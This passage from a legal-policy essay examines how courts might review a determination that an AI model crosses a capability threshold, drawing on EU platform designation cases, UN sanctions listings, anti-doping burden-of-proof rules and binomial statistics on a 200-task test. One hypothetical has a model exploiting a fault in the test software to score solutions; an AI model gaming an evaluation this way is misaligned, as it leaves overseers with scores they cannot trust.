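These outcomes are compatible with *Zalando*. For designations, the legislature left each provider to count its own users and allowed but did not require the Commission to write a common method. For the fees, the Commission had written a common method but put it in the wrong kind of document. A fee also changes with the exact number of users, whereas 70 million and 83 million users lead to the same designation. An authority can therefore leave a method unspecified when the result is clear without one, but it cannot introduce an essential method in the decision that applies it.

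The reasoning is harder to reconcile. In the fee judgments, the court also said that the number of users is a concept to be understood "uniformly and consistently throughout the DSA". Garot concludes that the Commission must now adopt a single method for every purpose, even though the DSA makes this optional. If so, it is odd that the Commission could designate Zalando without one. Appeals from both sides of this question are before the Court of Justice, which may resolve it.

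The fee judgments are probably the more important of the two for test-based coverage. If an authority announced for the first time, in an annex to a coverage determination, that the model gets three attempts at each task, a court could strike down the determination even if three attempts were a sensible choice.

### Attacking the threshold itself

Amazon did not dispute that more than 45 million people used its store. It argued that the DSA should not impose these duties on shops, because shops do not create risks to society as a whole. The Commission and a consumer organisation asked the court not to hear the argument. In its November 2025 judgment, the General Court of the European Union ruled that Amazon could make the argument, because a designation is invalid if the provision behind it is unlawful.

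This right would be valuable to AI developers because the period for suing over a new EU regulation is about two months, and a developer may not have planned its model by then. Under the court's approach, the developer can still challenge the threshold years later, once an authority has applied it to the developer.

Amazon lost on the merits. The judges accepted that the duties interfere with the freedom to run a business, since they can be expensive and technically difficult. But the legislature has broad discretion, and the court saw no manifest error in the legislature's view that very large marketplaces can spread illegal goods or infringe consumers' rights. It also found the user threshold "neither arbitrary nor manifestly inappropriate", according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *DSA* (2025). A developer that argued for a threshold of 65% instead of 60% would almost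 certainly lose too.

### What it takes to rebut a presumption

The DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if its size and user numbers exceed certain thresholds. The company can object, but its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, much as they must under the AI Act's compute rule. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, exceeded the thresholds but objected that TikTok did not yet have an entrenched position in the market. The Commission thought its arguments were too weak, and the General Court of the European Union agreed in *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024).

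ByteDance then asked the Court of Justice to overturn that judgment. The case reached its Grand Chamber in May 2026 as the first gatekeeper appeal, according to The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe's top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026). On 15 October 2026 Andrea Biondi, an Advocate General, who advises the judges, recommended dismissing the appeal. The opinion covers only some of ByteDance's arguments and does not bind the judges.

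Schrepel (2026) explains in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past* that Biondi would keep the General Court's test, which requires arguments to have a "high degree of plausibility". ByteDance had argued that raising doubts should be enough to force a fuller investigation. The arguments must be compelling and have no obvious weaknesses, and if they meet that standard, the Commission must open an investigation. Schrepel objects that this reverses the normal position in competition law, where the authority has to prove its case.

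Biondi would also require companies to send all their evidence with the original notification. This is strict, but platforms can do it because they already have their user figures. A treaty that copied this rule would need to let AI developers add test results later, because they may have to notify before training.

### Suing over a classification that has ended

Meta notified the Commission about its services on 3 July 2023. On 31 July it changed Facebook Marketplace, where people sell things to each other, and argued that, with new limits on listings, the service had fewer than the 10,000 business users that the DMA's presumption requires. According to *Procedural rigor meets digital regulation*, by the law firm De Bandt, the Commission dismissed this argument without opening a market investigation. It designated Marketplace on 5 September.

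The General Court annulled that part of the decision on 3 June 2026 because the Commission had made an error and not explained itself adequately. According to PwC's *Digital Markets Act*, the court assessed the decision on the facts and law at the time the Commission took it. The court upheld the designation of Messenger, Meta's chat service. The law firm Harneys, in *EU Court partially annuls Meta's “gatekeeper” designations under the Digital Markets Act* (2026), calls the ruling the first successful challenge to a gatekeeper designation.

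By then the Commission had already dropped Marketplace from the list, in April 2025, after Meta made further changes. For this reason Desmarais and Hajdari (2026), in *EU court partially sides with Meta*, describe the ruling as largely procedural. But the General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court* (2026) explains that Meta could still sue because a repeal ends a decision only for the future, while an annulment cancels it from the start. Meta was required to comply from 7 March 2024, so the unlawful designation had affected it for more than 13 months.

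An AI developer will often be in a similar position, because it may have replaced the model before the court rules. It would still want an annulment if it faced a fine for something it did while the determination applied.

Technius, the Cypriot company that runs the pornography site Stripchat, also kept suing after the Commission had removed its designation. Technius had reported 31.8 million monthly users, but the Commission thought Technius had artificially lowered the figure by excluding people who visited a page and left at once. The Commission's own estimate of about 62 million came from Similarweb, a web analytics company, and Technius complained about that choice of source (Husovec (2024), *Statement in Intervention*). At the hearing in November 2025, Technius also argued that newer data showed the site should never have been designated (Brandstätter (2025)).

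The General Court dismissed the action on 14 October 2026 (Baldari, 2026, *Il Tribunale UE conferma*). Punto Informatico's *Stripchat deve rispettare il DSA* reports that the court accepted the Commission's method. It adds that Stripchat must now meet the stricter duties, but overlooks that the Commission ended the designation in May 2025. The judgment confirms the Commission's decision for the period before then.

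The Stripchat dispute resembles a disagreement about which AI test runs to count. Leaving out very short visits halved the figure, much as leaving out failed runs could change a success rate. Judges will probably accept an authority's choice if it is reasonable and explained. Meta's success suggests they are less likely to accept a decision if the authority ignored a relevant objection.

### Duties, evidence and delay during the case

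Suing does not suspend a company's duties. To suspend them, the company must ask for an interim order and show that it has an arguable case, that waiting for a judgment would cause serious and irreparable harm, and that its interests outweigh the public's. In September 2023 Amazon won an interim order delaying its duty to publish an archive of advertisements. The vice-president of the Court of Justice overturned the order in March 2024, 20 months before Amazon's main case ended. Pornhub and another pornography site failed to get similar orders, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*.

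A company receives the case file in its own proceedings but may struggle to obtain other documents. In February 2026 the General Court refused a ByteDance lawyer's request for Commission documents about the TikTok designation. Comte (2026), in *ByteDance’s lawyer sees request for DMA documents rejected by EU judges*, reports that the documents fell under an exception protecting court proceedings. An AI developer that requested test transcripts under general freedom-of-information rules could also be refused, so the AI law should give developers a specific right to the transcripts.

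Other organisations can join a case but usually cannot start one. A trade association supported Zalando in its case, while the European Parliament, the Council and a digital rights institute supported the Commission (eucrim's *Case T-348/23*). To bring a case, anyone other than the addressee must normally show that the decision affects them directly and individually. A start-up that had built its product on a covered model would find that difficult, even if the delay put it out of business.

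The litigation is also slow compared with the life of an AI model, even when expedited. Zalando waited more than two years from designation to judgment, and Meta almost three. According to a court press release reposted in Lawyersweek's *Digital Markets Act*, ByteDance got a judgment within eight months of suing because the court agreed to an expedited procedure.

| Case | General Court | Appeals, as far as known in late 2026 |
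|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Lost, July 2024 | Advocate General recommends dismissal |
| Zalando | Lost, September 2025 | Zalando has appealed |
| Meta and TikTok fees | Companies won, September 2025 | The Commission has appealed |
| Amazon | Lost, November 2025 | Amazon and the Commission have both appealed |
| Meta (Marketplace) | Meta won, June 2026 | Any appeal was due by about mid-August |
| Technius | Lost, October 2026 | Technius has until about 24 December to appeal |

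Pornhub's challenge is still waiting for a first judgment. The court removed two others, by XNXX and XVideos, from its register in February 2026.

### When the decision comes from the United Nations

In all these cases, the body that made the decision was answerable to the court that reviewed it. A treaty might instead let an international agency decide which models are covered. The closest precedents concern UN sanctions, because a Security Council committee can list a person, and every UN member must then freeze that person's money.

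The UN Security Council's sanctions committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001 as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda. The EU copied the list into a regulation and froze his assets. Nobody told Kadi what the evidence was. When he sued, the lower EU court held in 2005 that it could not fully review a measure that only carried out a Security Council decision.

The Court of Justice disagreed in September 2008. It said it was reviewing the EU's regulation, not the UN resolution behind it, and that an EU law must respect fundamental rights whatever its origin. The court annulled the freeze because Kadi had been given no hearing and no effective access to a judge, but left it in force for up to three months. The Commission sent him a summary of the UN's reasons, considered his reply and froze his assets again.

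Kadi sued again and won. In its final judgment in July 2013, the Court of Justice held that the authority must show that at least one of its reasons for listing a person is well founded, and that the person does not have to prove innocence. If the authority cannot show the person some evidence for security reasons, the judges can examine it themselves and decide whether giving the person a summary is enough. If the authority withholds the evidence from the judges too, they must decide without it. In Kadi's case, one allegation was too vague and nobody had produced evidence for the others.

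Secret test tasks raise a similar disclosure problem. An authority may have good reason to withhold them from a developer, but not from a judge or a court-appointed expert. The developer could then get transcripts of the disputed answers with sensitive parts removed.

### A national court between the treaty and the listed person

A national court faces a conflict when the treaty requires the state to act against someone who has had no hearing. Applying the treaty may breach the constitution or a human rights convention, but if the court refuses, the state breaches the treaty, and a domestic court's ruling does not excuse the breach under international law.

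In *Ahmed v. HM Treasury* (2010), Britain's Supreme Court considered whether Parliament had authorised the Treasury to freeze several men's assets. The Treasury had acted under government orders based on the United Nations Act 1946, which lets ministers do what is "necessary or expedient" to carry out certain Security Council decisions. One order allowed a freeze on reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism, which went further than the UN resolution required. Another applied the UN's list and gave the people on it no effective way to challenge their listing. The court held that the Act's general wording did not allow ministers to override basic rights in this way.

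The judges refused to postpone the effect of their ruling. Within about two weeks, Parliament had passed an emergency law that restored the domestic freezes, but it then had to debate the powers openly and write a fuller statute. By the judges' reasoning, a British statute that required ministers to "give effect to decisions under the AI treaty" would probably not be enough to deny a developer access to the courts, because Parliament would have to say so expressly.

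The European Court of Human Rights avoided the conflict in another way in *Al-Dulimi v. Switzerland* (2016). A UN committee had listed Khalaf Al-Dulimi, whom it considered the former finance chief of Saddam Hussein's secret services, together with a company he managed. Switzerland moved to confiscate their assets. Its highest court checked that the names were on the list but refused to examine whether they belonged there. The European Court ruled by 15 votes to two that Switzerland had breached the right to a fair hearing. It read the UN resolution as allowing courts to check that a listing was not arbitrary, because the resolution did not expressly forbid judicial review. On that reading, Switzerland could have complied with both the resolution and the human rights convention.

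*Al-Dulimi* requires much less scrutiny than *Kadi*. A court checking for arbitrariness might ask only whether a real test took place on the right model and whether the developer could respond. Under *Kadi*, judges would want evidence that the score was correct.

Both courts required some review even though the UN Charter takes priority over other treaties. An ordinary AI treaty would not have that priority, so it would be a weaker basis for overriding the right to a hearing. However, a sanctions listing can leave someone unable to pay the rent without official permission. A duty to submit a model for a security review is much milder, so judges might accept a simpler procedure.

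### The Ombudsperson's record

Partly in response to *Kadi*, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson in 2009 for people on what is now the Islamic State and al-Qaeda list. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, talks to the petitioner and recommends whether to keep the listing. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless the sanctions committee unanimously decides to keep the listing or a member refers the case to the Security Council.

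By 2020, ten years after it opened, the office had completed more than 80 cases, and about seven in ten petitioners had won removal. Kadi was one of them, in October 2012, after 11 years on the list. The committee had not overturned any of the office's recommendations, which is a strong record for an office that cannot formally give orders. The removals suggest that many of the listings would not hold up under an independent review of the evidence.

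The success rate of petitions to the Ombudsperson does not show how many listings were wrong when the committee made them. The Ombudsperson considers whether the listing has a reasonable and credible basis today, so someone who has cut old ties can succeed even if the original decision was correct. People who petition may also have stronger cases than those who don't.

The Ombudsperson's office has weaknesses as a model for AI. It covers only one of the UN's sanctions lists, and petitioners do not see the full evidence. The post was vacant for almost a year from August 2017, and a later Ombudsperson, Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, resigned in 2021 over the office's lack of institutional independence. Still, petitioners can apply in their own names, which manufacturers cannot do under the UN's drug treaty.

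### How American judges treated a security judgment

In 2026, two American courts ruled differently on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had refused any restrictions. In August, a federal court in California held that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case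 (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

The two decisions concerned different statutes, so they do not strictly contradict each other. They suggest that a company has a better chance when it challenges the government's motive than when it disputes the government's view of a danger. Neither court had to review a test result, so the cases are only indirect evidence of how courts would review a decision that a model is covered. If an AI law depended on an official opinion that a model was dangerous, an American court would probably defer to that opinion. A rule based on 120 solved tasks would give judges something more definite to check.

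### The 200-task developer appeals to a national court

Suppose a national authority in Europe decides on 1 March that the model solved 126 of the 200 tasks and is therefore covered. The developer must then delay the release until a security review is complete. The developer argues that seven of the solutions should not count because the model exploited a fault in the test software. The predictions below assume that the national court follows the EU courts' approach.

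The developer can sue because the authority addressed the decision to it. If it asks the court to let it release the model before judgment, it will probably lose, because courts seldom treat financial harm such as lost sales as irreparable, and an early release would defeat the purpose of the review. It would have a better chance of interim relief if the review required it to hand over trade secrets before judgment, since the court could not undo the disclosure.

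It then asks for the transcripts of the seven solutions. If the tasks are secret, an expert appointed by the court can examine the full records while the developer's lawyers see an edited version. (Sports arbitration has its own rules on laboratory records.)

The judges are unlikely to mark the hacking tasks again themselves. They will check that the authority adopted the protocol in the legal form the statute requires, tested the right model, heard the developer and answered its main objections. What happens next depends on the evidence:

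- If the authority never addressed the objection about the seven solutions, the developer should win, because without them the total is 119. Meta won in a similar way over Marketplace.
- If the authority examined the seven solutions and gave sound reasons for counting them, the developer will probably lose, even if another expert would have marked them differently.
- If the authority should have excluded only four of them, the total is 122, and the mistake does not change the result.

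Suppose the developer wins in November. The annulment cancels the determination from 1 March, so the authority cannot fine the developer for ignoring it. But the authority can repair the software and test the model again. If the model then solves 123 tasks, a new determination will apply from its own date, perhaps leaving the developer a few weeks to release the model before then. The developer may also claim compensation for the lost months, but under EU law it would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach, and an honest mistake in marking would rarely qualify.

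### The same developer against an international agency

Suppose the treaty's own agency tests and lists a model, and each member state must enforce the listing. The developer cannot sue the agency in a national court, because international organisations normally have immunity. It has to challenge the national measure enforcing the listing in each country where it wants to release the model.

In an EU country, the developer could rely on *Kadi* if the listing took effect through EU law. The authority would then have to produce evidence that the model had solved at least 120 tasks, and it would probably lose if the agency refused to share its transcripts. A court in a country bound only by the European Convention on Human Rights might be satisfied that the listing was not arbitrary. In the United States, judges would most likely review the American agency's decision to adopt the listing, because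 the D.C. Circuit treated the Montreal Protocol parties' later decisions as political commitments.

Winning an appeal in one country would not remove the model from the international list. The developer might release it in France while Japan still enforced the listing, and the other parties could accuse France of breaking the treaty. A company that offers its model online would also find it hard to keep it to one country.

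The developer would therefore do better with an independent review panel attached to the treaty, open to companies and able to remove a model from the list everywhere. The panel would need to decide separately whether the model belongs on the list now and whether the agency was right to list it originally. The UN Ombudsperson, who assesses whether a listing is justified today, does not separate these questions. If the agency reruns the test in September and the model solves only 114 tasks, that may justify removing it from the list. Whether the developer broke the law by releasing the model in April still depends on whether the agency was right to list it in March.

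## Who must prove what when a test result decides liability

A court deciding whether an agency was right to list a model in March may find that the evidence fits either answer. The party with the burden of proof then loses. Sports bodies have had to decide which party should have that burden, because a laboratory result can end an athlete's career, and international anti-doping rules cover the question in unusual detail.

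### How anti-doping rules divide the proof

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), a Swiss foundation, writes the code that most sports follow. A new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Bird & Bird's *The 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*. Under WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), an athlete commits a violation if a laboratory finds a prohibited substance in their sample. Liability is strict, so nobody has to prove that the athlete took the substance deliberately or carelessly. Carelessness matters only when a panel decides the penalty.

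The anti-doping organisation must still prove the violation to the "comfortable satisfaction" of the hearing panel. This standard is higher than "more likely than not" but lower than "beyond reasonable doubt", and the panel must consider how serious the allegation is. Most countries apply a comparable standard to professional misconduct, according to the Code's comments.

Two rebuttable presumptions make the organisation's task much easier. One is that the panel presumes a testing method or decision limit (in some tests, the level above which a result counts as a violation) is scientifically valid if WADA approved it after consulting the relevant scientists, or if it has been peer reviewed. Athletes who want to dispute this must first notify WADA, which may join the case, and then show that they are more likely right than wrong.

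The other presumption is that an accredited laboratory followed the international standard for laboratories. To rebut it, the athlete must prove, on the balance of probability, that the laboratory departed from the standard. The athlete then has to show only that the departure "could reasonably have caused" the positive result. If the athlete does both, the organisation must prove to the panel's comfortable satisfaction that the departure did not cause the positive result.

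Suppose an AI treaty copied this rule, and a developer disputed the marks for seven of its model's 126 solutions. The developer might prove that the laboratory had updated the marking software in breach of the test protocol, and that the update could have caused seven wrong marks. The authority would then have to prove that the update had not caused them, perhaps by marking the same answers with the old software. Evidence that the laboratory had mishandled personal data would not help the developer, because a breach of an unrelated rule is no defence in anti-doping cases.

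Athletes cannot challenge WADA's choice of prohibited substances. A treaty body might want the same protection for its threshold, but that protection would be hard to reconcile with the EU court's decision to let Amazon challenge the user threshold in the Digital Services Act.

Most banned substances have no decision limit, so any reported quantity is a violation. *Are doping tests in sports trustworthy?* objects that some laboratories can detect smaller amounts than others, so whether an athlete tests positive depends on which laboratory tests the sample. A treaty that covered any model able to complete an attack even once would have a similar problem, since a laboratory with a bigger budget would find more such models.

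### The skier and the decision limit

On 29 January 2011 an official from the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) took blood in Otepää, Estonia, from Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian cross-country skier who had won two Olympic gold medals. A laboratory in Cologne reported that the blood contained synthetic growth hormone. Veerpalu retired the next month. In August a panel of the International Ski Federation (FIS) banned him for three years. The panel thought it was not in a position to review a testing method that WADA had approved. Veerpalu appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, a private tribunal in Lausanne.

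The body makes its own growth hormone, and the amount in the blood changes so much during the day that measuring the total reveals little. But natural growth hormone is a mixture of several forms, while the synthetic kind has only one, so an injection raises the ratio of that form to the others. The laboratory measured this ratio with two chemical kits. A violation required both kits to give results above their decision limits in both the first and second samples.

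| | Decision limit | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kit 1 | 1.81 | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Kit 2 | 1.68 | 3.07 | 2.00 |

All four results were over. But if the correct limit for the second kit had been slightly above 2.00, Veerpalu would have tested negative.

In *CAS 2011/A/2566 Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation*, arbitrators at the Court of Arbitration for Sport held that the federation had to prove that the growth hormone test itself was reliable, including its decision limits, because the federation's rules at the time presumed only that an accredited laboratory had worked properly. The arbitrators rejected nearly all of Veerpalu's other arguments, including his complaints about the laboratory's accreditation, the handling of his blood, and the effects of exercise and altitude. They found that the test could reliably detect growth hormone.

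They did not accept the limits. WADA claimed a specificity of 99.99%, meaning that only one clean athlete in 10,000 would exceed them. To be cautious, it had calculated limits separately for athletes of European and African descent and applied the higher ones to everybody. The published figures therefore depended on blood from only 45 men for the first kit and 48 for the second. Samples that small cannot show directly where the highest one in 10,000 would fall. Statisticians have to fit a curve to the data and extend it far past the largest measured value, so the answer depends heavily on which curve they choose.

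WADA had used a lognormal curve for its original study and a gamma curve for two later studies meant to check the first. The arbitrators accepted that the lognormal fitted the later data badly, but they also thought it would have produced significantly higher limits. The federation's experts at first said WADA had used the lognormal throughout, and the federation corrected this only after a second round of written questions. The arbitrators could not tell which results WADA had excluded as suspicious, or whether it had been right to exclude them. They had no evidence that the limits had been peer reviewed, so only WADA and the federation knew how the calculation worked.

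The federation also relied on the test's past results. More than 10,000 tests had produced 12 positives, and it considered at least eight of them genuine because the athletes had confessed, had medical permission or had not contested the finding. The other four cases were still open. If even two of those were false positives, the error rate would be about twice the 1 in 10,000 that WADA claimed, so these results could not establish WADA's figure.

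In March 2013 the arbitrators overturned the ban because the federation had not proved that the limits were right. They did not find the limits wrong, and thought new studies might well confirm them. They also noted many signs that Veerpalu had in fact taken growth hormone. AP's *WADA says HGH test validated by skier's ban* (2014) calls the ground for the decision a "statistical technicality", but this understates its importance, since a ratio of 2.00 cannot prove doping without a valid limit.

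WADA said in a statement quoted by FasterSkier, a skiing news site, that it would set the limits again using more samples. The next case to test its work involved Juha Lallukka, a Finnish skier who had also tested positive in 2011. A Finnish appeal board had cleared him, largely because of the Veerpalu ruling, but in November 2014 the arbitrators in Lausanne reversed that decision and banned him for two years. WADA said that all the earlier criticisms had been answered.

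Since 2015, the Code has included a presumption that approved decision limits are valid. Under that presumption, Veerpalu would probably have lost on the same evidence, because he would have had to show that the limits were more likely wrong than right, and the arbitrators did not believe they were. His best hope would have been to argue that the presumption did not apply because WADA had neither consulted the relevant scientists nor obtained peer review.

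How much an AI developer could rely on the Veerpalu ruling depends on what the threshold is for. WADA's limit rested on a scientific claim that clean athletes stay below it. If a treaty covers models that score above 60% only because the parties chose that number, the developer has no such claim to disprove and can dispute only the measurement. If the law treats a score of 60% as evidence that a model is dangerous, the authority may have to show how often harmless models score that high. For most tests of dangerous capabilities, it would struggle to find enough models to study.

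### Adding a margin for error

For some substances the rules do set a chosen threshold, and the remaining problem is measurement error. WADA adds a margin, called a guard band, to the threshold so that measurement error alone does not put someone over the limit. *Measurement uncertainty in anti-doping quantitative analysis for prohibited threshold substances* (2012) describes how these margins form part of WADA's decision limits.

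The threshold for the main breakdown product of cannabis is 150 nanograms per millilitre of urine. Laboratories may have a standard uncertainty of up to 15. WADA multiplies this by 1.645, which corresponds to a 5% chance of error in one direction, and gets a margin of about 24.7. It adds this to the threshold and rounds the total of 174.7 up to 180. An athlete who tests at 165 is probably over the threshold but has not committed a violation.

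Because the margin comes from the largest uncertainty that WADA permits, a more precise laboratory cannot fail an athlete whom a less precise one would pass. The American hemp rules let each laboratory use its own uncertainty, so whether hemp passes can depend on the laboratory's precision.

A margin can also allow for the limited number of samples in a study. Another growth hormone test combines two blood markers into a score. *Statistical methodology for age-adjustment of the GH-2000 score detecting growth hormone misuse* gives one of the test's limits, based on 947 results with an average of 6.54 and a standard deviation of 1.24. The 1-in-10,000 point is 3.72 standard deviations above the average, at about 11.16, and adding 0.19 for sample size brings the limit to 11.34. This extra margin shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so with only 48 it would have been about 0.83.

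### How the doping rules bind states and courts

The Code binds athletes mainly through the rules of their sport, which they accept as a condition of competing. Nearly every country has joined UNESCO's *International Convention Against Doping In Sport* (2005). The parties commit to the Code's principles, but Article 4 provides that the Code itself is not an integral part of the convention. They can meet their obligations through legislation, regulation, policies or administrative practices, and can rely on sports bodies to carry out much of the anti-doping work. Where appropriate, and in accordance with their own law, they recognise test results and sporting sanctions that other anti-doping organisations have handled in line with the Code.

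Article 3.1 of New Zealand's rules for 2027, published by the Sport Integrity Commission, repeats the Code's burden and standard of proof almost word for word, replacing the anti-doping organisation with the Commission.

This arrangement lets WADA revise its list of prohibited substances every year without any parliament having to act, and the changes take effect three months after publication. An AI treaty could copy it only in part. Sports federations can exclude athletes who don't accept their rules, but a developer needs no federation's permission to sell a model. The usual sanction in sport is a ban, which a private body can impose, but only a state can send someone to prison.

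Decisions of the Court of Arbitration for Sport can still be challenged in the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, but only on narrow grounds. Caster Semenya, a South African runner, challenged a rule of World Athletics, the sport's governing body, that required her to lower her natural testosterone below a set level before she could race internationally as a woman. The arbitrators rejected her challenge, and she appealed to the Swiss court. In 2020 it upheld their decision after considering only whether the decision was incompatible with public policy.

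In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 15 votes to two that Switzerland had denied the athlete Caster Semenya a fair hearing. According to the court's *Semenya v. Switzerland Q&A* (2025), a "particularly rigorous examination" is necessary when a sports body has imposed arbitration on an athlete, the dispute concerns the athlete's civil rights, and national law treats those rights as fundamental.

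The arbitrators were seriously concerned that athletes might be unable to keep their testosterone below the limit, but they left the matter open. The Swiss court gave this decisive factual question only a limited review. The European Court of Human Rights did not decide whether the testosterone rule was lawful. It found that the athlete's complaints about privacy and discrimination fell outside Switzerland's jurisdiction, as its *Violation of international athlete's right to a fair hearing* (2025) explains.

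Strasbourg Observers (2025), a blog on the court's case law, reads the judgment as arguably making most sports arbitration compulsory, so the right to a fair hearing would apply to it. An AI developer forced into arbitration by a treaty would have a weaker case than Semenya, because the European Court stressed the imbalance of power between athletes and the private bodies that run their sports, and thought judicial safeguards even more essential there than when a law requires arbitration. But the developer could still use the central criticism to argue that if arbitrators upheld a coverage determination while doubting that the test gave stable scores, a national judge should look into that doubt.

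### What a criminal court may presume

Strict liability with presumptions works in sport partly because the proceedings are not criminal. In the United States, *In re Winship* (1970) sets the limit for criminal cases. A New York judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112. The judge accepted that the evidence might not prove this beyond reasonable doubt, but state law required only that it be more likely than not. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the Constitution requires proof beyond reasonable doubt of "every fact necessary to constitute the crime", even when the defendant is a child.

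If the crime is releasing a covered model without a security review, the prosecution must prove that the model was covered. A jury may infer this from a test result, but under *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) the judge cannot tell the jury that it must presume it.

Legislators have some room to define the crime differently. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court let New York require a man accused of murder to prove that he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance, because this was a defence and not part of the crime. Congress could make it a crime to release, without a review, any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and provide a defence if the model scores below 60%. The prosecutor would have to prove how much compute was used, and the developer would have to prove the score. Such a law would probably be constitutional, since Congress could punish the release whatever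 the score. The law would not cover a dangerous model trained with less compute.

European law is more flexible. In 1979, Amosi Salabiaku went to a Paris airport to collect a parcel of food and left with an unlabelled trunk containing ten kilograms of cannabis. The French courts acquitted him of importing drugs but convicted him of a customs offence, under a law that presumed anyone possessing smuggled goods to be liable. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), the European Court found no violation of the presumption of innocence. It held that states may use presumptions of fact or law in criminal cases within reasonable limits that take account of what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence. The French courts had examined the evidence, and Salabiaku could have escaped liability by proving that events beyond his control were to blame.

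The court has treated punitive tax surcharges the same way, so this test is likely to apply to large administrative fines on developers too. A rebuttable presumption that an accredited laboratory followed the protocol would probably meet it, provided the developer could see the transcripts. A rule that made the laboratory's score conclusive would be much more likely to fail it.

Britain's House of Lords applied similar reasoning in *Sheldrake v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2004). Peter Sheldrake had been in charge of a car while over the alcohol limit. The law gave him a defence if he proved that he was not likely to drive before he sobered up. The judges held that it was fair to make him prove this, because the law aimed to prevent deaths and his own intentions were the best evidence of whether he was likely to drive. The prosecution still had to prove that he was over the limit.

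In a second appeal decided at the same time, a man faced up to ten years in prison for belonging to a banned organisation. The statute gave him a defence if he proved that he had joined before the ban and had taken no part since. By three votes to two, the judges reduced this to an evidential burden, so he had only to produce enough evidence to raise the defence, and the prosecution then had to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The majority thought an innocent person might find the defence very hard to prove when the group was secretive.

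A British court following these decisions might accept a law that requires a developer to prove that the file the authority tested was not the version the developer released, because the developer could settle this from its own records. Requiring the developer to prove that its model is incapable of hacking would be much harder to defend, since someone might always find a better way to use the model.

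### The burden and the 200 tasks

If the law covers any model that solves at least 120 of the 200 tasks in one official run, a model that scores 126 is covered unless the run was invalid. Statistical uncertainty matters if the law instead refers to the model's underlying success rate, because a single run only estimates that rate, and the score can fall above 60% by chance when the true rate is below it, or the reverse.

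In the simplest case, a model has the same chance of solving every task, and each attempt is independent. The number of solved tasks then follows the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. A model with a true rate of exactly 60% solves 120 of 200 tasks on average, but solves 126 or more in about 21% of runs. A score of 126 is fairly weak evidence that the true rate is above 60%.

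An authority that wants to limit false alarms to 5% needs a higher score, at least 132 tasks solved. A model at exactly 60% solves 132 or more in just under 5% of runs, but 131 or more in about 6.4%. If the developer has to show at the same error rate that its model is under the line, it needs a score of 108 or lower. If the score is between 109 and 131, neither side can prove its case.

| True success rate | 108 or fewer solved | 109 to 131 solved | 132 or more solved |
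|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 11% | under 1% |
| 55% | 41% | 58% | under 1% |
| 60% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 65% | under 1% | 58% | 41% |
| 70% | under 1% | 10% | 90% |

With a result of either 126 or 114, the developer wins if the authority has the burden of proof and loses if the developer has it, even though the best estimate of the model's rate at 114 is only 57%. If the authority has the burden, a model whose true rate is 65%, which is over the line, is not covered in more than half of all runs. A model at 55% is wrongly covered just as often if developers have the burden.

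More runs reduce the problem. If the authority runs the test five times, it has 1,000 results and needs 626 successes, or 62.6%, to show that the model is over the line, so an average of 126 per run would be enough. The developer needs 573 or fewer to show that it is under.

The simple calculation can overstate or understate the effect of luck. Suppose the AI model always solves 100 of the tasks, never solves 60, and has an even chance on each of the other 40. Its average is still 120, but it reaches 126 in only about 4% of runs, so that score would be strong evidence. If instead the tasks come in 40 groups of five, and the model solves either all or none of each group, luck has a much larger effect and the authority would need 150 successes instead of 132. An expert for either side could reasonably dispute the figure of 132, so the law should specify the calculation as well as the test.

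### Why 5% is not a standard of proof

The 5% error rate is the chance that a model at the line will score 132 or more. A court wants to know how likely a model that scored 132 or more is to be over the line, and that also depends on how common models over the line are. *Delta9-THC determination by the EU official method*, a paper on hemp testing, treats a 5% error rate as 95% certainty when it describes a result beyond the guard band as at least 95% likely to be over the limit, "i.e., 'beyond reasonable doubt'".

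Suppose an authority tests 100 models, of which 90 are just under 60% and ten are at 65%. About four of the 90 will reach 132 by luck, and about four of the ten will reach it on merit. Roughly half of the models that pass this "5%" test are therefore not covered. The authority could do better by considering other evidence, such as how similar models performed.

If a single model scores 126, a statistician who starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely would put the chance that its true rate exceeds 60% at about 80%. That could satisfy a court that asks what is more likely than not, but it would leave a criminal court with an obvious doubt. Judges generally refuse to express "beyond reasonable doubt" as a percentage, though, and nobody has converted "comfortable satisfaction" into one.

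These figures also assume that the test worked. If faulty software credited the model with eight solutions it had not found, a score of 132 should have been 124, and no calculation based on the 132 would reveal the error. Nor would it reveal that the testers had used the wrong version or started the model inside the network it was supposed to break into. A prosecutor who presented the 5% as the chance of a mistaken conviction would leave out these errors, which may be the larger risks.

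### Who should carry the burden

The best argument for placing the burden on developers is that they know far more about their models than any authority does. They have the training records, earlier versions and their own test results, and can usually run another test at little cost. If uncertainty counts against them, they have a reason to produce this evidence. The EU's AI Act already does this with its compute presumption, and the EU's courts have made a comparable presumption hard for ByteDance to rebut. Safety is another argument, because wrongly releasing a very dangerous model could do far more harm than delaying a harmless one for a few weeks.

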